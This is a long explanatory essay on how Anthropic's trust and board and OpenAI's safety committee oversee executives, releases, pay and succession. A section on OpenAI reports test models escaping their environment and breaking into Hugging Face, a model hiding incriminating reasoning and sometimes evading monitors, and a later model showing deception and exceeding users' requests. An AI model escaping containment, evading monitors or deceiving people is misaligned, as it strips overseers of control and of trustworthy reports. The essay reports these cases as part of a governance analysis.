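Anthropic has always had some way to change the trust without the trustees' consent, in case the experiment went badly. The older rules, as quoted in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, became stricter as the trust gained seats. Until November 2025, one way to do this required several approvals, including majorities of the founders' voting stock and of the Series A preferred shares, which early investors had bought.

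The later version, quoted in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, gave shareholders two ways to override the trust. The first required the founders' backing, at least 50% of the Series A shares and at least 75% of the other voting preferred shares. The second required 85% of all the general votes, excluding the trust's own. By October 2026 the charter no longer contained these provisions, according to loops, who found no clause in it that let shareholders override the trust. Converting the trust's special stock into ordinary shares required the trust's consent and large majorities of several other classes. loops guessed that the trust's founding agreement, which was not public, now set out how the trust could be dissolved.

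Neither old formula could apply unchanged to the listed company. Both counted preferred shares, which investors ordinarily exchange for common stock at an IPO, and both predate the Class F share, which would give the founders 50.1% of the general vote. If changing the trust still took 85% of that vote, as under the simpler formula, the founders would need only another 34.9 percentage points, or about 70% of the Class A votes. The founders alone could start or block a change that once required near-unanimity among shareholders.

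Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the October prospectus as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees side with them. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese account of a TechCrunch article, describes a rule that lets employees limit the trust's control over one "designated" director among its four. If the trust names someone to that seat, or removes its occupant without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the decision and send it to a vote of the employees.

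The trust's majority on the seven-seat board depends on this one seat. If the employees reject the trust's candidate, the seat presumably stays empty until the trust proposes someone they will accept. The trust must also keep a director it no longer wants if the employees reject the removal.

Daniela Amodei, a founder of Anthropic, sits on its nominating committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, explains that Nasdaq normally expects independent directors to do that job but exempts companies whose board one holder controls, and that Anthropic qualifies through the trust's Class T stock. Because the trust controls the board, Amodei may help decide whether the trust's choice of director goes to a vote.

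A good argument for this kind of check is that four or five trustees who answer to nobody could make a terrible mistake, and employees know more about Anthropic than most outsiders do. But employees also own shares in the company, and many joined because of the founders. A rule that gives them a say is likely to help the trust when it has persuaded the staff, and to hurt it in a dispute like OpenAI's in 2023.

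### Counting the votes in a dispute

In a hypothetical case, Anthropic's trust and the directors it has chosen lose confidence in Dario Amodei and want a new chief executive, but the founders object. The count below assumes that Razavi votes with the founders and that Anthropic follows Delaware's default rules for board meetings.

In 2023, four OpenAI directors acted by written consent without a meeting. The trust's directors could not do the same, because under the default rule for Delaware companies a board can act in writing only if every director agrees. The trust's directors would have to call a meeting and invite both Amodeis. Empty seats normally count towards the size of the board, so the quorum stays at four, and a motion needs the votes of more than half of those present.

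| Board | For dismissal | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven seats filled | 4 | 3 | Passes |
| All seven filled, but one trust appointee sides with the founders | 3 | 4 | Fails |
| One trust seat empty, all six vote | 3 | 3 | Fails |
| One trust seat empty, Dario Amodei leaves the meeting | 3 | 2 | Passes |
| One trust seat empty, all three opponents stay away | 3 | 0 | No quorum, so no valid vote |

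With a full board, the trust's four directors can meet and decide even if the other three stay away. If one of the trust's seats is empty, its three remaining directors need at least one opponent to attend to make a quorum. A vote to dismiss Amodei could then depend on whether he stayed in the room. A chief executive would often leave while directors discussed his dismissal. If he did, the motion would pass by three votes to two, but if he stayed and abstained, it would fail, because three is not more than half of the six present.

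Before the IPO, the charter gave the chief executive an extra vote to break ties, provided that he was a director and had no conflict of interest. He could not have used it in a vote on his own dismissal, because he would have had a conflict, but a tied motion to dismiss him would have failed anyway.

The rule would matter more for the board's other decisions while the seat stayed empty. If the charter adopted at the IPO kept the rule, the founders' side could turn a tied vote on the budget, a large contract or next year's strategy into a four-to-three win, even though Anthropic's published structure gives the trust the majority. If the new charter dropped it, ties would block new decisions, which would still usually favour the executives, because they run the company until the board tells them to do something different. Either way, the trust would be safest filling the vacancy before any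 dispute began.

Filling Kreps's old seat gives the founders their first chance to respond. If it is the designated seat, the nominating committee could refuse the trust's candidate and call an employee vote, which would give the founders warning and time to campaign among the staff. If it is one of the other three seats, the trust could appoint someone directly, and the founders would have to find another way to respond.

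They might try to persuade one of the trust's directors, since one changed vote would turn 4–3 into 3–4. A majority of the trustees could respond by removing that director and appointing a firmer replacement. Removal would be harder if the director held the designated seat, because the committee could refuse it and put the question to the employees. A director in that seat can therefore defy the trust more safely than the other three.

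Adding two board seats for the founders' allies would not obviously work, because the Class T directors must make up a majority of the authorised members, so the trust would be entitled to more seats as well. The Class F share cannot be used to remove the trust's appointees, but it could keep Amodei on the board. In 2023 OpenAI's directors removed Altman from the board and from his job at the same time. Anthropic's directors could dismiss Amodei as chief executive and his sister as president, but under Delaware law they could not remove either of them from the board. The new chief executive would therefore report to a board that still included both siblings.

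If Mowshowitz has read the prospectus correctly, the founders' best formal option is probably to win over the employees and join them in overruling the trust. Anthropic's employees have Class E votes on some matters and can also threaten to leave, as OpenAI's staff, who had no vote, did in 2023. The threat might be slightly less effective than it was at OpenAI, where a private share sale depended on Altman's return. Anthropic's shares trade publicly, so its employees don't need a particular chief executive to arrange a buyer, though a public fight over the company would probably lower the share price.

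Anthropic's contracts with its suppliers govern when it can draw on promised financing and what happens if it does not pay its rent. Zinner sees no sign that any supplier has used these rights to pressure the company. The suppliers would also have less immediate leverage than Microsoft had in 2023, because Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the share sales, against about $70.7 billion of commitments falling due in the twelve months after September 2026. A new chief executive could therefore pay the bills for a year without help from Google or Amazon, but would find it much harder to keep the researchers if all seven founders asked them to leave.

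With a full board, the trust's directors have the votes to dismiss Amodei. They would have a reasonable chance of making the decision last if some of the founders agreed with them. If four founders agreed, they would also control the Class F share and could replace Amodei as a director at the next election. If all seven founders were united against the trust and the staff were loyal to them, the trust would be in much the same position as OpenAI's board in 2023, but with somewhat better legal rights and much more cash.

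Mowshowitz expects the founders to run Anthropic for a long time and the trust to take over once enough of them have left. According to Reuters, when the Class F share lapses, the board will divide into three groups serving three-year terms, so only about a third of the directors will face election each year. An outside investor who bought most of the Class A shares would then have to wait to replace even the directors whom the trust does not choose. The trustees would no longer have to contend with the founders, and could appoint a majority of the board for as long as they kept their special stock. If that stock ever passed to someone with no commitment to the mission, the charter's public benefit provisions would still bind the directors, but the new holder would choose most of the directors who interpret those provisions.

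## Who decides on releases, pauses and safety limits

Replacing a director or chief executive is a slow way to change a decision about a single model. For decisions that recur with every new model, developers have written safety frameworks, which are published policies on the risks a company must test for and control before it trains a model further or releases it. These frameworks read as promises to the public, but they can also serve as agreements between a board and its executives.

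In the launch example, a rival may release a similar model within two weeks, and the safety team wants six more weeks of testing. Without a framework, the directors and the chief executive have to settle how much risk the company accepts while customers wait and the rival catches up. They could have discussed the risk a year earlier with no launch at stake, because nobody would have known then which model a rule would hold back. With a rule in place, they only need to establish whether the model meets it.

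Agreeing on a release rule in advance helps more when the rule sets a measurable limit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has agreed to release a model only if it helps with fewer than 10 of 1,000 attempts to plan a cyberattack, and the new model helps with 14. The chief executive can dispute the test or ask the board for an exception, but everyone will know that the model failed. If the rule merely requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimise" the risk, the chief executive and a director can disagree about whether 14 is low enough, and they still have to settle how much risk to accept.

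Published frameworks mostly contain the vaguer kind of rule. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined the policies of twelve developers and found that none set a measurable standard for safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its own rules.

### A release at OpenAI

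The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI must sufficiently minimise the associated risks before deploying a model that reaches the "High" threshold. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it.

OpenAI staff test the model and write one report on its capabilities and another on the planned safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company, reviews the reports and recommends what to do. Altman or a designated alternative makes the final decision, according to Stokel-Walker. Altman can reject the group's advice, and Stelling and colleagues point out that the framework also lets OpenAI's leaders decide without the group.

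OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is the main check outside management on the company's release decisions. When OpenAI set it up in its present form in 2024, its members were Zico Kolter, who heads Carnegie Mellon University's machine learning department; Adam D'Angelo, who had voted to dismiss Altman; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. The Decoder reported that senior managers would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases, and that the committee, along with the full board, could delay a release.

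The October 2025 memorandum with California's attorney general strengthened the committee's position by allowing it to require safety measures, including halting a release, even if the model meets OpenAI's own thresholds. Altman therefore cannot settle a dispute with the committee by showing that the company followed its framework. In an Associated Press interview carried by Fortune (2025), Kolter said the committee's concerns extend beyond catastrophes to "the entire swath of safety and security issues". The article gives the example of a chatbot that damages people's mental health.

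Kolter, the chair, serves only on the nonprofit's board, but the memorandum gives him "full observation rights" at the commercial company. The news agency UNB describes these rights as access to board meetings and all safety-related information.

Kolter testified at the *Musk v. Altman* trial that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models" (Lopatto and Field, 2026). He said that its requests for more data had held up a release at other times, and that nobody had pushed back. This is good evidence that executives listen to the committee, but weaker evidence that it can overrule them, because they may have agreed with the requests, and the public doesn't know which models he meant or how long the delays lasted.

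Not For Private Gain (2026) doubts that the committee has the means to do its job. Kolter says about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI. The committee consists of part-time directors, and the campaign group found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help it oversee the company. OpenAI has not published its interpretation of "safety and security" or the board resolution that defines the committee's authority, so outsiders cannot tell exactly which decisions the committee can block.

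### When the committee may hear too late

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in a cybersecurity test had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June and advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched the server and resumed the tests three days later. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI took a week to realise its own models were responsible.

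Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee heard about the earlier warnings. The important choices concerned how to run and monitor a test, weeks or months before any release, so directors who waited for a briefing on a finished model would have missed them. OpenAI has said the committee will oversee the investigation, which is sensible, but directors can do much more if they are warned in June than if they receive a report in August.

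The committee also depends on the staff who assess the models. The Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

### The Astra models

OpenAI first applied its Critical threshold in August 2026. It announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model under development, and would slow work on it until the right safeguards were in place. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) noted that the framework required this. Executives held back a valuable product because it had come close to a limit they had set before it existed, as supporters of written rules hope they will.

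The next step went less well, because the framework did not specify the safeguards a Critical model needed. OpenAI had planned to add them before any model reached that level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company was still rewriting the framework, and Not For Private Gain complained that OpenAI then designated Astra as Critical before finishing the rewrite. The company therefore had only a few weeks, with a launch waiting, to devise the standard and judge whether Astra met it, which is a situation a framework is supposed to prevent.

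OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, concluded that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm. In one set of jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards may catch many of the remaining 8.5%. But the framework contains no figure a director could use to judge whether the result was good enough.

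OpenAI released the model two days later as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra respected safety limits better than GPT-5.6 Sol but was harder to monitor. Developers monitor models partly by reading the reasoning they write before acting, and Astra was less likely to reveal incriminating information in its reasoning. When testers told it to evade OpenAI's monitors, it sometimes succeeded. A cautious director might have wanted to fix this before the launch, while an executive might reasonably have answered that a better-behaved model needs less monitoring. The overview does not record who accepted the trade-off or whether the committee agreed. Tomek Korbak, one of the safety researchers OpenAI dismissed that October, had worked on finding out why monitorability fell, according to Korbak and colleagues.

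On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what users had asked without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). This is the clearest case so far of a leading developer dropping a model over safety just before launch. However, there is no public evidence that the committee was responsible. Jain is a manager, and executives may have dropped the model themselves.

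No board, committee or trust at a leading developer is publicly known to have stopped a release against its executives' wishes. Kolter's two requests for delay come closest. The US government has intervened more visibly. Altman told staff in 2026 that the Trump administration wanted OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 to a short list of trusted partners first, and would approve access "customer by customer", according to The Next Web's *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*.

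### A release at Anthropic

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has placed more of the decision with executives. Under the May 2025 version, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive in charge of carrying out the policy, made "the ultimate determination" on whether a model's safeguards were adequate. Other staff reviewed the executives' conclusions in some circumstances, and Anthropic also sought outside experts' views. As under the 2024 version, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust received the decision and the supporting reports before deployment.

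| Part in a release | OpenAI, after October 2025 | Anthropic, policy of May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Advises | Safety Advisory Group | Internal reviewers and outside experts, in some cases |
| Decides | Chief executive or a delegate | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Receives information | Safety and Security Committee | Board and trust |
| Can stop the release | Safety and Security Committee | The board, under its general legal authority |

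The trust had a larger role in changing the policy than in applying it. Anthropic had to consult the trustees about amendments and get the board's approval. For an individual release, it just had to tell the trustees, who could then act only through the directors. A report the day before a launch satisfies a duty to give advance notice, but it leaves the trustees very little time to act.

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this policy with a third version, which no longer commits the company to pausing on its own. The earlier version had required Anthropic to pause training of more capable models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Stelling and colleagues note that the company published extensive reasons for the change. There is a respectable case for it, because a developer that stops alone may lose its lead to a less careful rival. But a director who wants a pause can no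 longer argue that the company promised one, and has to defend the pause on its merits, probably against executives who know more about the model.

Anthropic's listing did not clarify who makes the final decision on releases. Kevin Frazier, the University of Texas specialist, told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen any explicit requirement in the prospectus to defer to the board on releases. The directors could still order the chief executive to hold back a model, as at any Delaware company. They would have to choose to intervene, though, whereas a rule requiring their approval would make them consider every major release.

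### Anthropic's training delay of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, ten days after Anthropic completed its share sale, Dario Amodei announced in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Amodei wanted the time to improve security and alignment, and said that no incident had prompted the delay. Smaller-scale research continued. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

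Amodei announced the delay, but it is not public whether he made the decision alone, whether the directors voted on it, or whether anyone consulted the trustees. The directors probably knew, because a board would normally expect to hear about a six-week change to its company's main project, especially when the company has computing commitments as large as Anthropic's. But they may have only approved it without debate.

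It matters who decided, because a pause that a chief executive orders can end when he changes his mind. If Amodei acted alone, the delay is evidence of his caution but almost no evidence of the board's ability to restrain him. If the directors asked for it, outsiders have seen Anthropic's structure restrain him for the first time. A vote to approve Amodei's own proposal would fall between these cases. It would at least have given the directors a chance to settle what must improve before training starts in January, so that both sides could judge the restart against written conditions.

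The delay may also have been fairly easy to agree on. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The board and the chief executive would find it much harder to agree on a delay long enough for the company to fall behind the leading developers.

### How the frameworks score

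The December 2025 study by Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work at the nonprofit SaferAI, is the most detailed comparison of who does what under these policies. They scored each of the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking. Scores ranged from 0% for no mention of a practice to 100% for an exemplary commitment, and they marked down phrases such as "may consider". One researcher first assessed the governance criteria, and others reviewed the scores for consistency.

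Anthropic came first overall with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%, and the median was 18%. Governance made up a quarter of the total. Its criteria covered decision-making, advice and challenge, audit, board oversight, risk culture and transparency.

| Governance criterion | Anthropic | OpenAI | All twelve developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for deciding whether to proceed | 75% | 75% | Ten score at least 50% |
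| Executive risk officer | 75% | 0% | Eight score 0% |
| Committee advising management on risk | 10% | 90% | Only OpenAI scores above 25% |
| People who can challenge management | 25% | 50% | Seven score 10% or less |
| Internal audit | 25% | 0% | Seven score 0% |
| Board risk committee | 25% | 90% | Nine score 10% or less |
| Oversight body besides the board | 75% | 0% | Ten score 0% |
| Governance overall | 49% | 35% | Median 20% |

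Most developers have written down how they decide on a release, but few specify who can challenge the decision-maker. Google DeepMind scored 12% for governance, Meta 15% and xAI 16%. Only OpenAI and Naver, a South Korean internet company, scored strongly for a board risk committee. Naver earned its score because its framework leaves final decisions to the board or that committee.

The scores measure written commitments, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge, so a company may do more or less than it has published. They also do not measure how well a process works. Anthropic earned 75% for having a trust that receives reports, although the trust could not block a release. OpenAI's 90% for its board committee is based on a framework that predates the memorandum and omits the committee's explicit power to halt a release. The two companies' scores for outside oversight therefore look similar,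 although OpenAI's committee has much more direct power over a launch than Anthropic's trust.

The study also found clauses that let a company loosen its limits in response to a rival's conduct. Anthropic's May 2025 policy allowed it to lower the required safeguards if another developer had released a similarly dangerous model without them, on the grounds that Anthropic would then add little to the risk. OpenAI's framework has a comparable clause. In the launch example, the rival's release in two weeks could therefore change the rule as well as the commercial pressure, and the chief executive would have a legitimate reason to ask the board to reconsider. A fixed limit would avoid this, but it would sometimes hold back a model when similarly dangerous ones are already available elsewhere.

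A company can also rewrite its framework, and some have done so quietly. Between February and August 2025, xAI changed many statements of what it "would" do into what it "may" do. Google DeepMind's second framework named three councils that might review its decisions, but the third referred only to an "appropriate governance function". Companies need some way to amend these policies because boards can't foresee everything, but the danger is that a company will loosen a rule shortly before a launch the old rule would have blocked. A board could guard against that by applying stricter rules immediately and looser ones only from the next model onwards.

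### Rules from outside the company

Governments have begun to turn these voluntary policies into legal duties. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish and follow a framework that covers their approach to the models they use internally and describes the internal governance that puts the framework into practice. If they change it materially, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. The law lets each company choose who makes the decisions.

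A breach of California's law can bring a fine of up to $1 million, which is trivial for a company with billions in revenue, and Stelling and colleagues find it legally unclear what counts as a breach. Some critics have claimed that OpenAI broke the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. Despite the small fine, the law may still influence what happens inside a company, because Delaware's courts expect officers to report signs of lawbreaking upwards. Once a framework has legal force, an officer who learns that colleagues have skipped one of its steps has a much stronger reason to tell the board.

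The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models is more specific about roles. A developer that signs it can meet its governance commitment by having a board committee or another independent body oversee serious risks, and making the executives who run research and products responsible for managing them. A different executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors that work and must not also run the core business. Auditors or similar reviewers tell the board or the independent body whether these arrangements work. Signing is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act binds developers of the most capable models whether or not they sign.

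Appointing a separate risk executive addresses a weakness at both OpenAI and Anthropic, where the chief executive has to weigh the case for a launch against the risks and then decide. The risk executive can argue for waiting without also having to meet a sales target. This works only if the risk executive has direct access to the board, because the chief executive can overrule a risk officer who reports only to him.

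In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which serves as its official framework in California and as the public summary of its safety policy under the European code. OpenAI described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond legal requirements. Not For Private Gain objects that the new policy omits the Preparedness Framework's promise to stop developing a model that reaches the Critical threshold, and the Safety Advisory Group's responsibility for judging whether safeguards are sufficient. If that is right, OpenAI could abandon some of its most important commitments without breaching the policy that California enforces. The Safety and Security Committee could still insist on them, since its power to halt a release does not depend on either document.

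The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that developers signed in September 2026, focuses on checks inside the company. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will choose their auditors before they know what the auditors must check. Directors at all six have a practical reason to help choose the auditor, because if it reports only to the chief executive, the directors will depend on him to pass on the findings.

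## Mandates, appraisal, pay and succession

Six developers have agreed to hire auditors, who will check how each company controls its models. Directors are still responsible for judging the chief executive, which most of them rarely do. Holden Karnofsky, who sat on OpenAI's board while Altman and Amodei were falling out, later wrote about why boards are often bad at judging chief executives.

### Great power and little practice

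In the 2022 essay *Nonprofit Boards are Weird*, Karnofsky argues that nonprofit directors can dismiss the chief executive or close the organisation, but may meet only a few times a year, seldom have a clear description of their duties, and face almost no consequences for neglecting them. People with that much power over an organisation usually work there full-time, know what they are responsible for and answer to somebody. A nonprofit usually has no equivalent of a commercial company's shareholders, who can vote out a poor board.

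When an organisation is doing well, its directors have little to decide. They may serve for years before they use their main power, which is to dismiss the chief executive, and then have to use it for the first time in an emergency, as OpenAI's directors did in 2023.

Karnofsky recommends that directors focus on a few duties, most importantly deciding whether the right person is running the organisation, and otherwise stay out of the way. To decide that, they need regular reviews of the chief executive's performance and time to meet without the chief executive.

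Karnofsky based his argument on experience rather than data. When he wrote the essay, he sat on the board of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and on four others, but more than half of his opinions came from boards he had dealt with as a funder. He warned that anything resembling a complaint about one organisation was about at least three, so the essay is not a disguised account of OpenAI. He also guessed that only about half of it applies to commercial companies. OpenAI and Anthropic fall between nonprofits and commercial companies, because a nonprofit or a trust chooses most of their directors but investors supply most of their money.

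Large funders also act as a check on chief executives, and they often investigate an organisation more thoroughly than its directors do. But a funder mainly protects its own interests, and in 2023 Microsoft's influence worked in Altman's favour.

### Six routine tools

A board can get the practice it lacks from routine work.

| Tool | What goes in | What comes out | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
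| Written mandate | The decisions the board wants to take itself, with limits on money or risk | A list of what the executives may decide alone | Executives split or relabel a decision to keep it under a limit |
| Yearly strategy review | Results against the last plan, forecasts, and at least two options | An approved strategy and the assumptions behind it | Directors see one finished plan and can only react to it |
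| Appraisal | Aims agreed in advance, and evidence from staff and auditors as well as the chief executive | A written judgement and, if necessary, a warning | The chief executive supplies most of the evidence |
| Pay and equity | The results of the appraisal, and an estimate of how long the risks will last | Salary, bonus, shares and their conditions | Gains from the share price dwarf everything else |
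| Conflict-of-interest rules | A register of outside jobs, investments and family ties | Recusal, sale of an investment, or resignation | People do not declare their interests |
| Succession plan | Candidates for an emergency and for a planned handover | A successor who has agreed to serve | The successor is loyal to the person they would replace |

### A sample mandate

The mandate below is for an invented developer. The board reserves three decisions to itself:

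- whether to start a training run that will cost more than $1 billion
- whether to release a model in the top risk category of the company's safety framework
- whether to sign a contract that gives an investor, supplier or government a veto over the company's choices

It delegates three to the chief executive:

- the release of every other model
- products, prices and ordinary contracts
- the hiring, pay and dismissal of staff, except the head of safety

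If the head of safety objects in writing to a delegated decision, the chief executive must put it on hold, and the board must vote on it within five days.

In the launch example, suppose the new model falls below the top risk category. The chief executive can release it without asking anyone, but the head of safety objects because the safety team wants six more weeks. The directors then have five days to hear both sides and vote. The rival's release is still more than a week away, so if the directors approve the launch, the company has lost little by waiting for the vote.

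Only the board can dismiss the head of safety, because a chief executive with that power could keep the trigger from being used by threatening dismissal. The opposite problem would arise if the head of safety objected to everything. The board would be drawn in repeatedly, for five days each time, and the directors would end up running the company.

The clause on vetoes would have helped in Altman and Amodei's 2019 dispute over the Microsoft contract, because the directors would have had to vote on any veto and both men could have read the minutes. The mandate might not have helped with ChatGPT unless somebody had objected, because the executives regarded it as a minor research release. A duty to send the directors a list of coming releases would have been easy to add.

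Anthropic once had something like a list of reserved decisions, though it protected investors at least as much as the mission. According to loops, earlier versions of Anthropic's certificate required certain matters to be approved by either 61% of the directors or the investors' director. On a board of seven, 61% means five directors, so the trust's four appointees could not have approved these matters by themselves. Anthropic did not publish the agreement that listed them.

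### What OpenAI changed in 2024

After WilmerHale's review in March 2024, OpenAI announced new corporate governance guidelines, a stronger conflict-of-interest policy, a whistleblower hotline and additional board committees. Maginative's *OpenAI Board Reappoints Altman, Adds Three New Directors After Review* describes a "Mission & Strategy" committee that would guide how the company carried out its core purpose. Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a new director who had run the Gates Foundation, brought some of the experience the board had lacked in 2023.

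A committee on mission and strategy gives directors a regular time to discuss disagreements about goals, which had previously come up mostly in private quarrels. But Tong and Tiwary (2024) reported that the board gave few details about its improvements. The announced changes did not include a yearly appraisal of Altman or a succession plan, though the guidelines may cover both.

### Strategy reviews and appraisal

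Directors need to know what a strategy assumes before they can review it properly. On Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus, the company is building its business on "closing the loop" (using AI to develop better AI) and expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. Directors who approve such a plan should know how soon the executives expect it to work and what result would make them reconsider.

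A year is also a long time between reviews at these companies. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 45% in the third quarter of 2026, which Mowshowitz did not consider good growth. He also took the prospectus to mean that Anthropic would not slow down unless the whole industry did. Five weeks later Amodei announced the six-week training delay. If Mowshowitz read the prospectus correctly, the delay was a departure from that strategy, and a board should discuss even one this small before it becomes a new strategy.

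An appraisal needs aims that the directors can check. They can judge more easily whether a chief executive told them about every serious security incident within 48 hours than whether he "led responsibly". They need the total number of incidents from the security team or an auditor, because a chief executive who hid three of eleven incidents and disclosed the rest on time would report a perfect record of eight out of eight.

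Appraisal also lets a board raise concerns with an executive before resorting to dismissal. If OpenAI's directors had given Altman a written warning after Toner checked the GPT-4 approvals, he could have responded to it. WilmerHale later faulted the directors for not giving him a chance to respond in 2023. A warning would also have made a second episode much easier to explain to the staff.

### Outside interests and departures

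Altman's investments outside OpenAI make the company's conflict-of-interest policy unusually important. He owned shares in Reddit when OpenAI agreed to license the site's posts in May 2024. OpenAI disclosed his stake and said its chief operating officer had led the deal and its independent directors had approved it. In 2025 Altman stepped down as chair of Oklo, a nuclear power company that might sell electricity to OpenAI.

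These precautions are sensible, but when a chief executive recuses himself from negotiations with a company he partly owns, the chief operating officer who negotiates instead knows about that stake and still reports to him afterwards. Directors can also check only the interests they know about, which is why Toner's complaint about the startup fund mattered.

The Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *OpenAI has 'full confidence' in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* reported that two directors' companies, D'Angelo's Quora and Taylor's start-up Sierra, ran chatbots that relied partly on OpenAI's technology. A director in that position has a reason to avoid a quarrel with his supplier's chief executive, but D'Angelo still voted to dismiss Altman in 2023.

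The board that took over in November 2023 also announced a non-voting observer seat for Microsoft, according to OpenAI. Observers generally do not owe the company a director's duties. Microsoft gave up the seat in July 2024.

Sometimes recusal is not enough and a director has to leave. Reid Hoffman left OpenAI's board in March 2023, saying he wanted to avoid conflicts with the AI companies that his venture capital firm, Greylock, was investing in. He had also co-founded Inflection AI, which was building a rival chatbot. Anthropic's chief product officer, Mike Krieger, faced a similar conflict as a director of Figma, which makes design software. He resigned from its board in April 2026 (on the 14th, according to AI Directory), after a report that Anthropic might offer competing tools.

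This list leaves out Jay Kreps because his reason for leaving Anthropic's board in May 2026 is unconfirmed, and loops only presumes a conflict of interest. Directors also leave for ordinary reasons. Luke Muehlhauser, for example, left Anthropic's board to focus on his work at Open Philanthropy, according to Anthropic.

A director's resignation over a conflict of interest can change who controls the company. Hoffman's resignation helped make a majority against Altman possible, and Kreps's left Anthropic's trust without its majority for months. A board that strictly enforces its conflict rules therefore needs replacements ready, or the resulting resignations may decide unrelated disputes.

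### What executives earn, and for what

Shares give an executive a strong reason to want the company to succeed. Each of Anthropic's seven founders holds between 231 million and 244 million shares, worth between $19 billion and $20 billion at the offer price of $83, according to *Anthropic’s 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly* (Gerut, 2026). Dario Amodei's salary rose to $1.4 million in July 2026, so a 1% move in the share price changes the value of his stake by roughly 140 times his annual salary.

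Gerut reports that Dario Amodei received $654,167 in salary and about $13 million in stock and options for 2025. *Anthropic IPO filing shows CEO Dario Amodei earned $18M last year* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives a higher figure, taken from a prospectus that Reuters saw before the public filing. Both amounts are tiny compared with the value of the shares he already owned.

In 2026 Anthropic granted Amodei about 1.4 million more options and 2.9 million restricted stock units, which are promises of shares. The stock units pay out in quarterly instalments over several years if he stays at the company. Gerut mentions no safety condition. Yet Anthropic has said that the trust can, for example, ensure leaders are "incentivized to carefully evaluate future models for catastrophic risks". Awards that depend only on time and service don't create that incentive.

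The 2026 awards also give the board little leverage. If the directors dismissed Amodei and he lost all of them, he would lose less than 2% of his holding. The directors also can't easily reward one founder for a good appraisal or penalise another for a bad one, because Anthropic pays all seven the same. Equal pay does remove a common cause of quarrels among founders, and at Anthropic such quarrels could also decide who controls the Class F share.

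SpaceX, which owns xAI, gave Musk two awards totalling 1.3 billion restricted shares, which depend partly on non-financial goals. Both require the company to reach certain market values. One also requires a human colony on Mars, and the other requires data centres in space. A board can make pay depend on a safety result in the same way. But an award for putting data centres in space gives an executive a reason to build computing capacity faster, even if the safety team objects.

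No leading AI developer has announced that its chief executive's pay depends on AI safety results. The closest precedent is at Microsoft, which decided in 2024, after serious security failures, to base part of its senior leaders' pay on progress in cybersecurity.

An executive can fail completely on safety and still receive most of a bonus that is partly tied to it. Suppose 80% of a bonus depends on revenue, rising in proportion to it, and 20% depends on safety. An executive who beats the revenue target by 20% and fails completely on safety still gets 96% of the full bonus (0.8 × 1.2). The board could avoid this by paying nothing unless the company meets a minimum safety standard. A bonus for having no incidents also rewards people for not reporting them, so it is safer to pay for completed tests and prompt reports.

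The size of a safety bonus relative to an executive's shareholding also matters. A delay that cut Anthropic's share price by 1% would cost a founder more than $190 million on paper, so a $1 million safety bonus would have little influence. The same bonus might well influence a hired executive with $20 million in shares, who would lose only $200,000. Safety pay is therefore probably more useful for the managers who run tests and launches than for founders.

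### How equity can join a board and its executives against the mission

Suppose, with invented numbers, that launching now rather than waiting adds $10 billion to a company's value but brings a 2% chance of an accident that would cost the company $200 billion and everyone else $1 trillion. On average, the shareholders gain $6 billion, because 2% of $200 billion is $4 billion. But the risk costs outsiders an average of $20 billion, so the world as a whole loses $14 billion.

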